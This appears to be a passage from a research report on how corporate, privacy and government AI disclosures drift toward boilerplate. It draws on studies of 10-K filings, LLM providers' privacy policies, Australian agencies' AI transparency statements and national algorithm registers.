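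Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure"*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in a study as high-level as that of Dyer and colleagues. The caution is fair, because they measured features of the text but did not test whether readers learned less from it.

Brown and Tucker studied the section in which managers discuss the year's results, using reports from 1997 to 2006. Companies rewrote the section less and less over the period, and the stock market's reaction to the rewriting also weakened. This looks like drift, since the section was old and new rules on other topics couldn't have diluted it. But the market may have reacted less because of a change in readers rather than in the reports.

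### When repeated text is useful

Cohen and colleagues argued that changes in companies' reports contained information that investors missed. They compared quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's previous ones. Share prices did not react when a company published a heavily rewritten report. But an investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed their reports least, and bet against those that had changed them most, would have earned an extra 0.34% to 0.58% a month over the following year. The changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

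Changes to the risk section, which contains some of the most repetitive text in the annual report, were the most informative. They predicted returns of 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 3.2% a month based on the test statistic that Cohen and colleagues report, but even the low end would interest an investor.

"Lazy Prices" uses Baxter International, an American maker of medical products, as its main example. Baxter's reports had changed little from year to year until the one it filed in February 2010. The previous report had warned of possible further charges over Baxter's Colleague infusion pump, but the new one warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Mentions of the pump almost tripled, yet the share price didn't move. In the spring the *New York Times* reported that regulators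 were tightening the rules on infusion pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks.

Companies typically repeat what they last reported, so an edit usually means that someone had a reason to revise the text. A reader who compares two versions can skip the thousands of repeated words and read only the new ones. Changes to boilerplate can therefore be informative even when each version, read alone, tells the reader very little.

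Comparing a report with the previous year's version is useful only if the organisation edits the text when its circumstances change. If it never updates the text, the comparison reveals nothing, and if it rewords everything each year for style, the meaningful changes are hard to find. Someone also has to make the comparison. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that investors download the average annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after its publication, although many read it elsewhere.

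Software classified 86% of these edits as negative in tone, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because companies can be sued for omitting bad news. If so, liability made these reports more informative. A specific statement can be used as evidence against its author, but staying vague is also risky when courts punish omissions.

Other research also suggests that risk sections inform investors. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and concentrated on the kinds of risk they faced. Investors' assessments of risk moved with the text. Dyer and colleagues likewise found longer risk disclosures at companies with more volatile shares. These results are consistent with the evidence of boilerplate, because differences between companies'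 risk sections can inform investors even if most of the words are padding. The findings do rule out the simplest complaint, that risk sections are all the same and nobody learns from them.

### Website privacy policies

Privacy policies are a closer match for AI disclosures in some ways. They describe how an organisation handles a technology, their readers are mostly members of the public, and very few readers have a financial stake in the wording. Amos and colleagues collected more than a million English-language policies, dating from 1997 to 2019, from the Internet Archive's saved copies of over 130,000 websites.

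The median privacy policy grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. That is a 74% increase, although Amos and colleagues call it a doubling. De Montfort University reported a steeper rise in a separate study by its researcher Isabel Wagner, from an average of just over 1,000 words in 2000 to more than 4,000 in 2021. Wagner's sample leaned toward the most visited websites, which tend to have longer policies, and a few very long policies can raise an average more than a median.

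Vague phrases also became more common. The share of policies containing "may collect" rose by 22 percentage points between its lowest and highest levels, and the share containing "may include" rose by 24. Amos and colleagues treat this only as a hint that policies were becoming more ambiguous. That caution seems right, because longer documents are more likely to contain any given phrase, and "may" is sometimes accurate, as when a site collects an address only from customers who order something.

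Their comparison with practice is more worrying. Web beacons are tiny, usually invisible images that let a company detect when someone has opened a page. An earlier study had found them on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular websites, but only 25.8% of the policies from 2019 mentioned them. The two figures cover different sets of sites, so the true gap may be smaller. Some policies may also have covered beacons with a phrase such as "similar technologies", which the search would have missed, but wording that vague would not have helped the reader. Mentions of cookies, which most people had heard of, matched actual use quite closely.

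Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this kind of gap, but neglect would produce it too. For example, a small business may install an advertising tool without knowing that it uses beacons. In either case, only researchers who looked at the websites themselves could discover the problem.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, caused the largest burst of rewriting in the collection. Policies that used its vocabulary in early 2018 had grown by an average of 136 lines since the previous version, compared with 15 lines for the others. In *Evolution of Composition, Readability, and Structure of Privacy Policies over Two Decades*, Adhikari, Das and Dewri (2023) used software to label every sentence in the same collection by subject. From 2000 to 2017, more than half of the policies had nothing on how users could see, correct or delete their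 data. By 2019, more than 70% covered it. The two teams' findings are consistent, but they don't confirm each other independently because both teams used the same policies.

A policy can cover a topic without giving readers much information about it. Adhikari and colleagues quote eBay's 2018 policy, in which the company promised to dispose of personal information once it was no longer necessary to keep it, in line with its own retention and deletion policies. Customers could learn from this that eBay had a retention rule, but not how long it would keep their address. Adhikari and colleagues also found that introductory and generic sentences were among those companies edited most often, though each edit changed the meaning very little. Companies rarely edited their statements on how long they keep data but changed them a lot when they did, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how much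 a statement changed.

Researchers disagree about whether privacy policies have become vaguer overall. Amos and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared several thousand policies from before and after the GDPR and found that disclosures generally became more specific. Belcheva and colleagues studied website policies and found a growing proportion of vague statements. Both findings could be right if companies added the details the law required and surrounded them with cautious text.

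### Privacy policies for language models

AI companies have published privacy policies for longer than they have published safety frameworks, so there is already a short record of policy versions to compare. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) gathered 74 versions from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, up to August 2025, and identified 3,463 sentence-level edits between consecutive versions.

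On Tao and colleagues' main measure, the policies became slightly less vague. The share of sentences containing at least one hedging word, such as "might" or "sometimes", fell from 81% in 2023 to 76% in 2024 and 75% in 2025. The measure is crude, since a single "sometimes" is enough to count a whole sentence as vague. Several providers also entered the collection in late 2023 or afterwards, so part of the fall may have come from newcomers that hedged less. And because the policies got longer, the average number of hedging words in each rose from around 200 to around 300. Tao and colleagues note that policies for ordinary software scored lower, at 72%, but that figure is from 2021 and doesn't show how other companies were writing in 2025.

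The individual edits are more revealing than the averages, and they go in both directions. OpenAI renamed a section called "California privacy rights" as "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced the name of the California law with "local law". The new wording covers several states and won't need updating whenever another state passes a law, but Californians can no longer learn from it which law protects them. Mistral, the French developer, once said it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data, and later weakened this to "good practices".

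Policies became more detailed after regulators pursued particular companies. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for processing data and notices about model training. xAI, the developer of Grok, added a section for European users nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court over the company's use of Europeans' data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mostly instructed federal agencies, had no visible effect on the policies. Tao and colleagues call these coincidences in time, not proof of cause. Still, the timing doesn't fit the idea that legal pressure simply makes companies say less. Companies can respond differently to a regulator who objects to missing information than to a plaintiff looking for a broken promise.

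New products had a similar effect. In December 2023, Mistral removed a statement that it did not collect private or customer data and instead described what it did collect. The policy became longer and less reassuring because the business had changed.

Tao and colleagues also found signs of copying. In March 2023 Anthropic's policy described what happened when users rated an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon. Very similar sentences later appeared in the policies of xAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. It looks like these companies imitated Anthropic because they were uncertain how to describe chatbot ratings, a new kind of data with no standard wording. The passage was fairly concrete, so copying it may have spread useful detail. But copied text can remain after the product has changed, or describe a feature the copying company never had.

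Providers have been moving material from their main policies into separate notices, which could mislead anyone who measures drift. In February 2025, for example, xAI put European privacy rights into an addendum. A researcher who reads only the main policy would record a loss of detail, even though it is still available through a link that many readers won't follow.

### AI in companies' risk sections

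Companies must tell investors about important risks to their business, so annual reports now contain a lot of text about AI. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies most often cited legal and competitive risks. Many of the passages were generic or did not explain what the company was doing about the risk.

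Such a fast spread has at least two explanations. Many companies and their competitors started using AI during those years, so they had something new to disclose. Also, once a few large companies had included a paragraph on AI, lawyers at other companies would have found it awkward to leave one out. Earlier experience with risk factors suggests that the companies least affected by AI will have written the most generic paragraphs.

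The figures don't show drift. Most of these companies had no AI passage in 2020, so their generic passages are mainly first attempts. The passages also describe how AI might hurt the company, which is what investors want to know. Someone denied a loan by a model would want to know how the company's AI might hurt other people.

### What carries over to AI disclosures

Boilerplate spread in annual reports, and investors overlooked informative edits, even though investors can profit from understanding a report better than others do and courts can punish companies that mislead them. Most AI disclosures have less attentive readers. Nobody profits from spotting a changed sentence in an Australian agency's transparency statement, and the Standard sets no sanction for a poor statement. The argument that silence looks suspicious should therefore have little force there.

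Weak enforcement also removes one reason for vagueness. An Australian agency that publishes a bland statement probably copied another agency, had little AI to describe, or gave the job to someone who spent little time on it, rather than being vague to protect itself from shareholders. Those causes would make a statement generic from its first version. Agencies that barely use AI should have the blandest statements, much as the steadiest companies wrote the most generic risk factors.

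California's SB 53 penalises false statements and broken commitments but does not require a minimum level of detail, which gives developers a reason to soften their commitments over time. Under the similar American approach to privacy policies, modest promises were also the safe ones. The EU's AI Office has powers of inspection, so it has a better chance of objecting to missing information, as the Italian regulator did.

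Drift may also be too slow to see yet. Annual reports lost about 0.7 specific items (names, numbers or dates) per thousand words each year. At that rate, an Australian statement of average length, 554 words, would lose about four such items in ten years, and less than half of one between its first and second versions.

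## What do Australian agencies' AI transparency statements tell the reader?

Around a hundred Australian agencies had to answer the same short list of questions about AI by 28 February 2025, so their answers are easy to compare. Two research teams read most of the statements in late 2025. *APS AI Tracker* (Swift, 2025), a project at the Australian National University, has also saved a copy of every statement each day since November 2025, so researchers can look for the first signs of drift.

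### The questions

Both teams read statements written under the first version of the Standard. The Australian Government's list of required information, which stayed much the same in the December 2025 revision, had seven items:

- the agency's reasons for using AI or considering it
- its types of AI use, chosen from two fixed lists
- any use in which people may deal directly with AI, or in which AI may significantly affect them, without human review
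- how it monitors its systems and protects the public
- its compliance with the government's AI policy
- its compliance with relevant laws
- the date of the last update

An agency can answer the second item by choosing from fixed lists of four "usage patterns", such as workplace productivity and image processing, and six "domains", such as scientific work and fraud detection. "Workplace productivity" could mean tidying up meeting minutes or summarising a complaint against a nurse, and the agency doesn't have to say which.

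### Empty answers and useful ones

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, asked whether the statements would inform an interested member of the public. They collected 110 statements, including some from bodies that had published voluntarily, and one member of the team read and coded them all. The team first planned to check each statement against the Standard's requirements, but soon found that an agency could meet every requirement and still tell the public very little, a problem they called literal compliance.

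| Problem | Statements, out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Repeats or paraphrases the Standard's wording on public impact | 19 |
| Doesn't address human oversight | 14 (7 from agencies that use AI) |
| Doesn't mention an accountable official, whom every bound agency must appoint | 11 (8 from agencies that use AI) |
| Mentions an official but gives no role or contact details | 7 |
| Leaves it unclear whether the agency uses AI | 5 |

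Most agencies avoided each of these problems. But the 19 repetitions concern only one of the seven items, and the team didn't count empty answers to the other six, so literal compliance may be much more common than that. Only one person did the coding, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have disagreed.

The unclear statements tended to rely on a single vague word. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, wrote in 2025 that "We may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions", which could mean that staff used AI every day, used it occasionally, or only planned to use it. The Australian Federal Police wrote that they were "exploring opportunities to enrich data". Weatherall and colleagues point out that enriching data could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who will commit a crime. Other agencies, including the National Anti-Corruption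 Commission, wrote that they were only running trials and would publish a detailed statement afterwards, although the Standard makes no exception for trials.

Some agencies did much better under the same rules. IP Australia, which registers patents and trade marks, disclosed that the public deals directly with a fully automated tool for checking trade marks. Someone who knows this can ask how the tool works or whether a person will look at the result. The Australian Research Council gave the name, phone number and email address of its accountable official. Another 14 bodies stated clearly that they didn't use AI.

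### The Treasury's sentence

The best example of literal compliance comes from the Treasury. In its 2025 statement it wrote that it did not use AI in ways that people "may directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This sounds reassuring, but it is hard to say what it rules out. Suppose that three versions of the fictional Boat Licensing Office published the same sentence:

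1. The first uses AI only to summarise internal meetings, so the public has no contact with it.
2. The second lets a model decide which letters staff answer first. This affects the public without any human involvement, but only by delaying some replies for a day, so the office does not consider it significant.
3. The third uses a model to recommend which licences to refuse, and an officer approves each refusal.

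All three kinds of office could defend the sentence as true. An applicant who has lost a licence would mainly want to know whether the office was the third kind, but couldn't tell from the sentence.

Weatherall and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the Standard, which combined direct contact, significant impact and human review in one item. An agency could comply by restating that item in the negative. The researchers recommended three separate questions: whether the public interacts with an agency's AI, whether the AI significantly affects the public, and whether it makes any decisions without a person.

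The December 2025 revision kept the combined item, but the Australian Government has since split it. The current wording refers to a central register of statements that opened in March 2026, so it must have been written after that. Agencies must now state whether people may interact directly with AI or its outputs and, separately, whether any use may significantly affect the public. If either is true, they must add a brief overview. The wording no longer includes "without human review", so the third office could not leave out its refusals on the grounds that an officer approves them. But agencies no longer have to identify decisions that software makes alone, which was the third question that Weatherall and colleagues wanted.

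### What fills the statements

Pan and colleagues sorted the 2,923 sentences in 101 transparency statements into ten categories to measure how much agencies wrote on each subject. Every statement mentioned compliance with rules, with an average of 8.2 passages. Only 74% mentioned how AI affects the public, with an average of 1.6 passages, and only 41% defined AI. The Standard partly explains the emphasis on compliance, since two of its seven items are about it.

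The median statement was 498 words long, roughly a ninth the length of the mobile app privacy policies that Pan and colleagues used for comparison. But both kinds of document scored at about grade 14 for reading difficulty, so a reader would need some university education.

Pan and colleagues found passages on monitoring in 92% of statements, while Weatherall and colleagues reported that very few agencies described how they monitored or evaluated their AI. The findings differ because Pan and colleagues' monitoring category includes internal policies, staff training and the appointment of an accountable official. An agency could count as covering monitoring without mentioning any test of its software.

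Pan and colleagues also describe several habits that make it harder to learn what an agency does, such as defining AI narrowly. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, excludes analytics that follow fixed rules because, it says, such software doesn't infer anything from the data. This fits the international definition that the government uses, but it leaves a gap. Suppose the Boat Licensing Office trains a model on old cases and learns from it that the office usually refused first-time applicants with large boats. The office could turn this pattern into a fixed rule and stop using the model. It could then leave the rule out of its statement, even though the rule would preserve any unfairness in the old decisions.

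The gap matters in Australia because of Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients after averaging their annual income. The calculation was simple arithmetic, so an agency with a similar scheme today might not consider it AI. Weatherall and colleagues note that from 10 December 2026, agencies covered by the Privacy Act must publish information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. Those policies may describe some of the systems that AI transparency statements omit.

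Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often describe their AI by listing what it doesn't do. Services Australia, Veterans' Affairs and the Administrative Review Tribunal all rule out decisions by AI alone. Outsiders can check such denials, but the accompanying promises of human review are less useful. Pan and colleagues found that agencies generally did not explain how staff carried out the reviews or how often they intervened, so a reader can't tell whether officers examine each case carefully or approve it with little scrutiny. The Australian Bureau of Statistics was more forthcoming and disclosed that people taking part in its census test could use a generative AI chatbot.

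Small agencies frequently refer the reader to a bigger one. The Office of the Special Investigator, which looks into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan, gets its IT services from the Attorney-General's Department and the Australian Federal Police. It explained in its statement that its use of AI followed their policies. This is probably accurate, and it saves a small office from writing policies it doesn't need. But someone who wants to know how the office uses AI has to read three statements, two of which are about other organisations.

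Naming a product may not show how staff use it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many agencies list, is a chatbot built into office software. An official could use it to shorten an email or summarise a sensitive briefing for a minister. Pan and colleagues argue that buying from a large vendor helps control risks such as data leaks, but not the risks that arise from what staff ask the chatbot to do.

Pan and colleagues nevertheless reach a fairly favourable conclusion. They think the statements exist mainly to show who is responsible for AI within an agency and what limits the agency has set. They don't consider the lack of technical detail a failure, because in their view the scheme was never meant to provide it.

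This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that agencies don't publish error rates or describe their models. It works less well for the Treasury's sentence, because a plain answer would have needed no technical detail. The scheme also doesn't always achieve the more modest aim, since 18 of the 110 statements Weatherall and colleagues read either didn't mention an accountable official or gave no information about one. The current Standard has the more ambitious goal of making it easy for the public to understand how agencies use AI and how it may affect them.

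### How many statements are missing?

Published counts of missing statements range from zero to 72. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall, October 2025) reported the first results of the project that became the 110-statement study. The researchers could easily find only 29 statements among 224 federal bodies, and a deeper search turned up 101 links. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the scheme, then told them that all 92 bound entities had published statements. It repeated the claim of full compliance in March 2026, by which time 94 agencies were bound (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* (APS AI Tracker) gave a different count in June.

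| Source and date of count | Bodies considered | Statements found | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello y Villarino and colleagues, October 2025 | 224, including exempt bodies | 101 | No separate figure for bound bodies |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2025 | 173 that they considered bound | 101 | 72 |
| Weatherall and colleagues, February 2026 | 208, including exempt bodies | 110 | 30 that may be bound |
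| Digital Transformation Agency, March 2026 | 94 bound agencies | 94, plus 20 voluntary | 0 |
| APS AI Tracker, June 2026 | 126, including 11 exempt | 112 | 3 |

The disagreement arose mainly because nobody had published a list of the bodies bound by the policy. Pan and colleagues worked from the government directory, which probably includes many small boards and offices that the Digital Transformation Agency doesn't treat as separate entities. Weatherall and colleagues were more cautious and left out companies, courts, defence bodies and some bodies that might share another's statement, which left 30 doubtful cases. The Digital Transformation Agency considers all 30 to be outside the policy, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

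The official count isn't completely reliable either. The list of 92 compliant entities included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014, according to the government directory. Weatherall and colleagues could find neither a statement nor a website for it.

The Digital Transformation Agency's register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, opened in March 2026 and has settled some of the argument. It links to the statements and separates mandatory ones from voluntary ones. The mandatory list includes the Net Zero Economy Authority, one of the 30 doubtful cases, so the researchers were right to ask about at least that one. But the Digital Transformation Agency does not check or endorse other agencies' statements, so its claim of full compliance means only that every bound agency has published something.

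A body can also get off the list of missing statements by publishing one that tells the public little. The Safety, Rehabilitation and Compensation Commission was another of the 30 on that list. In June 2026, it explained in a statement (SRCC, 2026) that it has no staff of its own, relies on the workplace insurer Comcare for its systems, and follows Comcare's approach to AI. Readers have to go to Comcare's statement for the details.

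### What changed after a year

Most agencies' first yearly review was due by the end of February 2026, so some old and new versions can now be compared. This comparison illustrates the changes at a handful of agencies and can't show what happened across the government. Three are included because researchers had criticised their 2025 wording, and the others because their changes are instructive, which makes them even less representative. *APS AI Tracker* has no copies from the scheme's first nine months. A language model wrote the tracker's summaries of the changes for most of the departments below, and these may list a detail as removed when it has only moved.

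Treasury improved the most criticised sentence in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement*. In the February 2026 version, the department stated that its AI does not interact directly with the public or make decisions, and that "All use of AI at Treasury has human oversight". The first two claims are much clearer than the sentence they replaced. For instance, they rule out a public chatbot. The third still doesn't specify what the oversight consists of. The new text appeared less than three weeks after Weatherall and colleagues published their criticism, but that may be a coincidence, since the yearly review was due anyway.

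The Treasury then also became less specific about who is accountable. Until June 2026 it identified its Chief Information Officer as the accountable official. According to APS AI Tracker's *Treasury*, the department now writes only that it has appointed an official, and it has replaced the officer's title in the contact details with a general email address. The tracker labels this edit "noise", perhaps because most of the other changes were to punctuation and phrasing. Readers relying on that label would have missed the one change that made it harder to see who was responsible.

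The eSafety Commissioner's statement became much more informative. In the June 2026 version of its *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement*, the regulator listed current uses of AI instead of writing that it "may employ" it. These uses include transcribing meetings, suggesting keywords to staff and generating a synthetic voice to read text aloud. eSafety also wrote that it was exploring using AI to sort disturbing images so that staff see fewer of them. It mostly kept these plans separate from current uses, though some headings still mix the two.

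Only one version of the Federal Police's statement is saved, from June 2026. The sentence about enriching data is still there, but APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* also reproduces a list of six capabilities, including audio transcription, translation and object recognition, and notes how far the police use each one. Weatherall and colleagues quoted only the sentence, so it isn't clear whether the list is new. If it was already there in 2025, their criticism was a little harsh. The police write that they cannot publish full details without damaging operations, but that the Commonwealth Ombudsman and other oversight bodies can see classified information.

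Two large departments expanded their statements considerably. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* records that in February 2026 the department replaced a vague description of its trials with the names of its tools and examples of their use, such as summarising transcripts of parliamentary hearings. The department also dropped an uninformative promise that "efforts will be made" to protect the public, and published a table showing which requirements it had not yet met. In the text APS AI Tracker saved, the department gave itself until 1 December 2026 to make named people accountable for each use of AI, a deadline that an overseer can check.

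Home Affairs, which runs Australia's borders, replaced its February 2025 statement with one written in March 2026. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* lists several new disclosures, including predictive models for screening cargo. The department identified SmartGate, the automated passport gates at airports, as its only AI that interacts with the public. But it removed its definition of AI, which makes it harder for readers to tell what it might have left out.

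The Department of Education's statement came closest to going from specific to generic. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*, the April 2026 rewrite removed examples such as sorting correspondence and helping with legal reviews, as well as a promise that people who contacted the department would not be talking to a chatbot. The rewrite also added an unqualified statement that staff make all decisions, so it wasn't vaguer on every point.

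The Department of Veterans' Affairs disclosed more about its AI but made fewer commitments. In February 2026 it revealed that software analyses the text of some responses in veterans' claims, though staff still decide the claims, and that it planned to test a tool for reading claim documents. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* also records that the department dropped its commitments to monitor how staff use AI and to review its transparency statement every year. Dropping the annual review matters more here than it would at other agencies because the department belongs to the defence portfolio and publishes voluntarily, so the policy doesn't require it to keep the statement up to date.

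Some agencies' wording also became more alike. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) rewrote its statement in the same month as eSafety, to which it is closely linked; eSafety at one point refers to "ACMA staff". Both agencies now write that they do not "currently deploy AI in direct interactions with the public" and that AI will not make final regulatory decisions without human judgement. Both also disclosed more uses than before, so their statements became more specific as they converged. But APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* notes that ACMA stopped identifying its accountable official by title. ACMA also weakened a commitment not to plan AI services for direct public use into a description of its current practice.

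Copying between agencies may be fairly common. APS AI Tracker's *Reading the data* counts 175 shared passages, and in 81 cases one agency added the passage well after tracking began and others followed. Only five of the 175 appear in the Digital Transformation Agency's own statement, according to APS AI Tracker's *The template effect*, although many agencies use that statement as a template and Swift attributes much of the shared language to it. Most of the passages must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as other agencies or unpublished drafts.

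That page also ranks statements by the share of their text that is original. The health department scores 0%, but it appears in the ranking twice, under its old and new names, so its statement is probably being compared with itself. The Federal Police score 99%, although Weatherall and colleagues singled them out for vagueness, so a statement can be original and still uninformative.

Many of the additions may reflect new rules more than greater openness. The revised policy of December 2025 requires agencies to keep an internal register of their more important AI uses and assess the impact of each. Agencies don't have to describe this work in their transparency statements, as Weatherall and colleagues note, but some do. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* records that the financial regulator added mentions of its register, impact assessments and compulsory staff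 training in March 2026. These details are specific, but they describe the regulator's procedures more than what its AI does.

Agencies were also using more AI by 2026 and had more to disclose, so longer statements don't necessarily mean that officials had become more candid. Some agencies were slow to review their statements. APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* shows that the department's two versions are dated fourteen months apart, two months longer than the Standard allows. Agencies that last updated their statements in February 2026 have yet to answer the separate questions about direct contact and significant impact, and their next review is due in February 2027.

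## What do public algorithm registers record, and what do they leave out?

An algorithm register has a separate entry for each system, so an agency can't cover everything it does with one reassuring sentence, as the Australian Treasury did in 2025. Officials can still fill entries with stock phrases, leave fields blank or omit a system entirely. Readers can see that a field is blank, but they can't tell from the register that a system is missing.

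### A British record, field by field

Each record under the British standard has two tiers. Tier 1 is a summary for the public, with the tool's name, what it is, why the organisation uses it and a contact email address. Tier 2 is for specialists such as journalists and researchers. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) lists the Tier 2 fields, which include the supplier, procurement procedure, training data, human review, appeals and risks. During the pilot, the public saw only Tier 1 and had to request Tier 2. Organisations now publish both tiers.

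Pi and colleagues describe the entry that the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published in 2022 for DARAT, a tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The forces published it voluntarily, before the tool was in use and two years before the duty on central government began.

| Part of the record | What the forces published | Value to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Officers would use the tool to grade the risk of future harm | Shows that the tool would affect people in danger |
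| Data | A detailed account of the sources used to build the tool | A researcher can ask what those sources miss |
| Risk factors | A list of 46 | A domestic abuse charity can challenge each one |
| Impact assessment | A note that one would follow before deployment | None |
| Stage | Pre-deployment | Out of date, because the project is on hold |

Most of this record is too specific to be boilerplate, since few other organisations could publish those 46 factors unchanged. The one stock phrase is the promise of an impact assessment, in which the forces would have had to explain what could go wrong. As of 2025 they had not added the assessment, though they had promised it only before deployment, and the system was never deployed. But they also hadn't updated the record to say that the project was on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from a report by Amnesty International.

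The DARAT record became less useful without becoming any vaguer, because the project changed and the text didn't.

Other Tier 2 fields vary in how easily an official could answer them with a platitude. The current template has fields for the supplier's number at Companies House, the British company registry, and for the model's version, both of which are hard to answer vaguely. "Benefits", "human review" and "risks and mitigations" leave much more room for vague answers. Under "human review", the fictional Boat Licensing Office could write "Trained staff review all outputs" without telling an applicant how often staff disagree with the model.

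Pi and colleagues point out that British records cover impact assessments and measures against risks, but they don't count how many records contain a real assessment or a concrete measure. DARAT is therefore one example and can't show how common either is across the register. Two police forces chose to publish the DARAT record, and a department that has to publish may write less.

Nobody outside an organisation checks its records. A senior official is responsible for keeping them accurate, and the organisation decides which changes are large enough to require an update. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews of its entries and some penalty for missing or incomplete ones. The government has since made the standard mandatory for departments, but it has not added reviews or penalties, apart from the weak check at spending approval.

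### What the forms leave out

The British template had a field for an impact assessment, so readers could see that the police forces hadn't provided one. Most registers have no such field. Das and Guha looked for their 23 types of information in 8,368 records from registers and international catalogues that cover 72 countries. Every register named each system and the organisation responsible for it, and nearly all described the system and recorded whether it was in use. Fields that would help someone challenge a decision were rare.

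| Type of information | Registers with a field for it, according to Das and Guha |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| Outside evaluation | France, United States |

These counts are probably a little low. Pi and colleagues show that the British template has fields for both appeals and risks. According to Janssen's bachelor's thesis, *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (2023), the Dutch register also had a field for the appeal procedure in 2023, though the Dutch government has since changed its form. Das and Guha may have used the searchable list of British records, which gives only a summary of each. That would also explain why they found the British records almost 100% complete. Still, adding Britain to two rows of the table doesn't change the overall pattern much.

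Structural omissions like these are the easiest to fix because a government can add a field for every agency at once. Getting agencies to fill it in is harder. Das and Guha examined 187 pairs, each consisting of a register and one type of information its form covers. In 115 pairs (61.5%), every eligible record had an answer, while in 24 (12.8%), fewer than half of the eligible records had one.

The forms that ask for the most types of information were often the least complete. Colombia, Mexico and Singapore matched Argentina's perfect completion rate, but Singapore's form covers only eight types of information, nearly as few as Argentina's. In Das and Guha's count, only the American form has a field for appeals, and agencies usually leave it blank.

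Governments don't seem to be settling on a common form. In Das and Guha's test, registers launched within two years of each other had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for those launched further apart. Chance alone produced a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The two most similar forms belong to Chile and Colombia, but the next most similar pair is Mexico's register and a European catalogue, so copying between neighbours may not explain the similarities.

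The test covers the forms as they stood in mid-2026, not what the agencies wrote in them. It can't show whether any government had changed its form over the years.

### What a blank field means

Germany has no federal register with compulsory entries. The closest equivalent is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), a platform where public bodies can voluntarily list their AI systems. It describes itself as a central transparency register. MaKI opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it listed 115 in use and another 205 at other stages, from planning to phase-out.

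In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) turned a proposal for a national register into a checklist and applied it to MaKI. The platform recorded basic facts, such as a system's purpose and owner, fairly well. It also gave each system a risk class, but not the reasoning behind it. The fields for data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data, were blank for every system the researchers analysed, and no agency explained why.

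This blank has at least three possible explanations. The system may not need an assessment, the agency may have done one and kept it private, or the agency may have broken the law. An overseer can't tell which is true, though one sentence from the agency would have been enough to explain it. Peljto and colleagues caution that their charts give a missing agency logo the same weight as a missing assessment of people's fundamental rights.

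The study also covered Plattform Lernende Systeme, which listed 1,305 AI projects and contained no information on risk. The omission seems less damning because the platform exists to showcase German research and industry, not to hold public agencies to account.

The Dutch Algorithm Register has similar gaps. One entry describes a system that Customs uses to pick goods for inspection according to risk. The system is in the "impactful" category, but under "Impact assessment" the entry says only "Field not filled in". Customs last changed the entry in December 2024. The same field is blank in an entry, last changed in September 2025, for a model that checks claims to a lower rate of property transfer tax.

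Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024) record that since December 2023, officials have received an error message identifying any field they leave empty or incomplete. Because these blanks remain, the field for impact assessments must be optional or the message must be easy to ignore.

Compulsory fields can also be unreliable, since officials may write anything to fill them. In an early Dutch entry that Janssen found, the answer to whether the algorithm used the national register of residents was "no", but the explanation in the next field was that it did. Both fields counted as complete despite the contradiction.

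### Systems that never reach the register

The Dutch register is growing quickly for a largely voluntary scheme. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 1,034 in July 2025, 1,421 in April 2026 and 1,450 by 5 June. Das and Guha counted 1,507 in the summer of 2026.

The government once planned to make registration a legal obligation, according to an older page on the Algorithm Register. But in September 2025 the Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), a junior interior minister, wrote to parliament that a legal duty was not opportune for the time being. The minister relied instead on standards that auditors could check, and asked the government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. The minister added that the ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of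 that year.

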